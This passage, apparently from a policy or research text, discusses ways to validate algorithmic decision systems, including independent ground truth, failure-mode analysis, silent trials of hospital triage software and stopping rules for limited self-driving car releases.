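A system trained on nurses' scores will look accurate if the test also uses nurses' scores. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, propose that developers answer and document a series of questions about whether the predictive task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. Answering them takes some staff time. Getting an independent standard can be much harder, since a hospital has to wait for patients' outcomes and an employer has to interview people it would normally reject. Where the records already exist, comparing two training targets, as the health-cost study did, is an easy way to start.

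Content moderation may have no objective standard for checking a filter's decisions. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that without objective ground truth, human judgment is unavoidable. A platform could show that its filter follows the written policy by having trained people who have not seen the earlier decisions check it, but it could not prove that the filter is right about what is hateful. A law requiring that proof would amount to a ban on such filters.

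### Looking for errors that people did not make

A test for the human flaw will miss new flaws in the AI system. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of software that grades essays by looking for sophisticated vocabulary. Its grades may closely match teachers' grades, because good writers tend to use such words, but it cannot assess whether an essay is logical or true.

Raji and colleagues suggest borrowing a procedure from aerospace called failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis. Engineers list how each part could fail, what would happen next, and how they would notice. For Waymo, one entry might have been that the software misclassifies the car as blocking a school bus. The work takes specialists' time and never ends, because no list is complete. A regulator can reasonably require a documented search, but not proof that there are no new flaws. Companies rarely publish such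 internal audits, so the requirement would do little for outsiders unless companies also had to disclose the results.

### Recording the output without using it

In a silent trial, people keep making the decisions while the software scores the same cases and nobody acts on its scores. Similarly, according to Kalra and Paddock, car developers can analyse what a car would have done if the safety driver had not taken over, and whether it would have crashed. A hospital could run triage software alongside its nurses for several months and compare the decisions of both with what the patients turned out to need.

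During the trial, the hospital would pay for both the software and the nurses. If the software was better, patients would go without its help, but its mistakes would hurt nobody. The hospital would have to hide the scores from the nurses to keep their decisions as an independent baseline.

Reviewers can save money by checking only the cases where the software and the nurse disagree, but they will miss flaws the software learned from nurses. If nurses overlook tired diabetics and the software has learned to do the same, the two agree and the reviewers don't check those cases. Reviewers therefore also need to check a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

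Silent trials work less well when the decision changes what happens next. An employer still learns nothing about applicants its recruiters reject, and other drivers don't react to a car that only calculates when it would have braked.

### Limited release with a stopping rule

For rare harms and effects that appear only in use, Kalra and Paddock propose pilot studies, scheduled safety reviews and rules that change as evidence arrives. Such a pilot would be stricter with a stopping rule, which sets in advance the amount of harm at which the pilot must end.

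Suppose a regulator lets a fleet drive 10 million miles but will stop it at the 13th injury. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 8 injuries over that distance. If injuries occur independently, this rule would wrongly stop a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers about 5 percent of the time. It would stop a fleet twice as dangerous about 76 percent of the time. By then, that fleet would have caused roughly five more injuries than human drivers would over the full 10 million miles. One crash can injure several people, so a real rule would need a somewhat higher limit or would have to count crashes instead.

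Those extra injuries are the main drawback of the proposal, and some of the people hurt would be pedestrians and other drivers who never agreed to take part. The rule would also provide almost no evidence about deaths, since human drivers would cause only about 0.1 deaths over the same distance. Habits such as rolling through stop signs need a separate limit, because they rarely injure anyone.

The regulator has to set these limits before the release. Otherwise a company with bad results one month can always ask for another month. Someone outside the company also has to be able to check the counts. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislators consider requiring hiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU already requires of very large online platforms.
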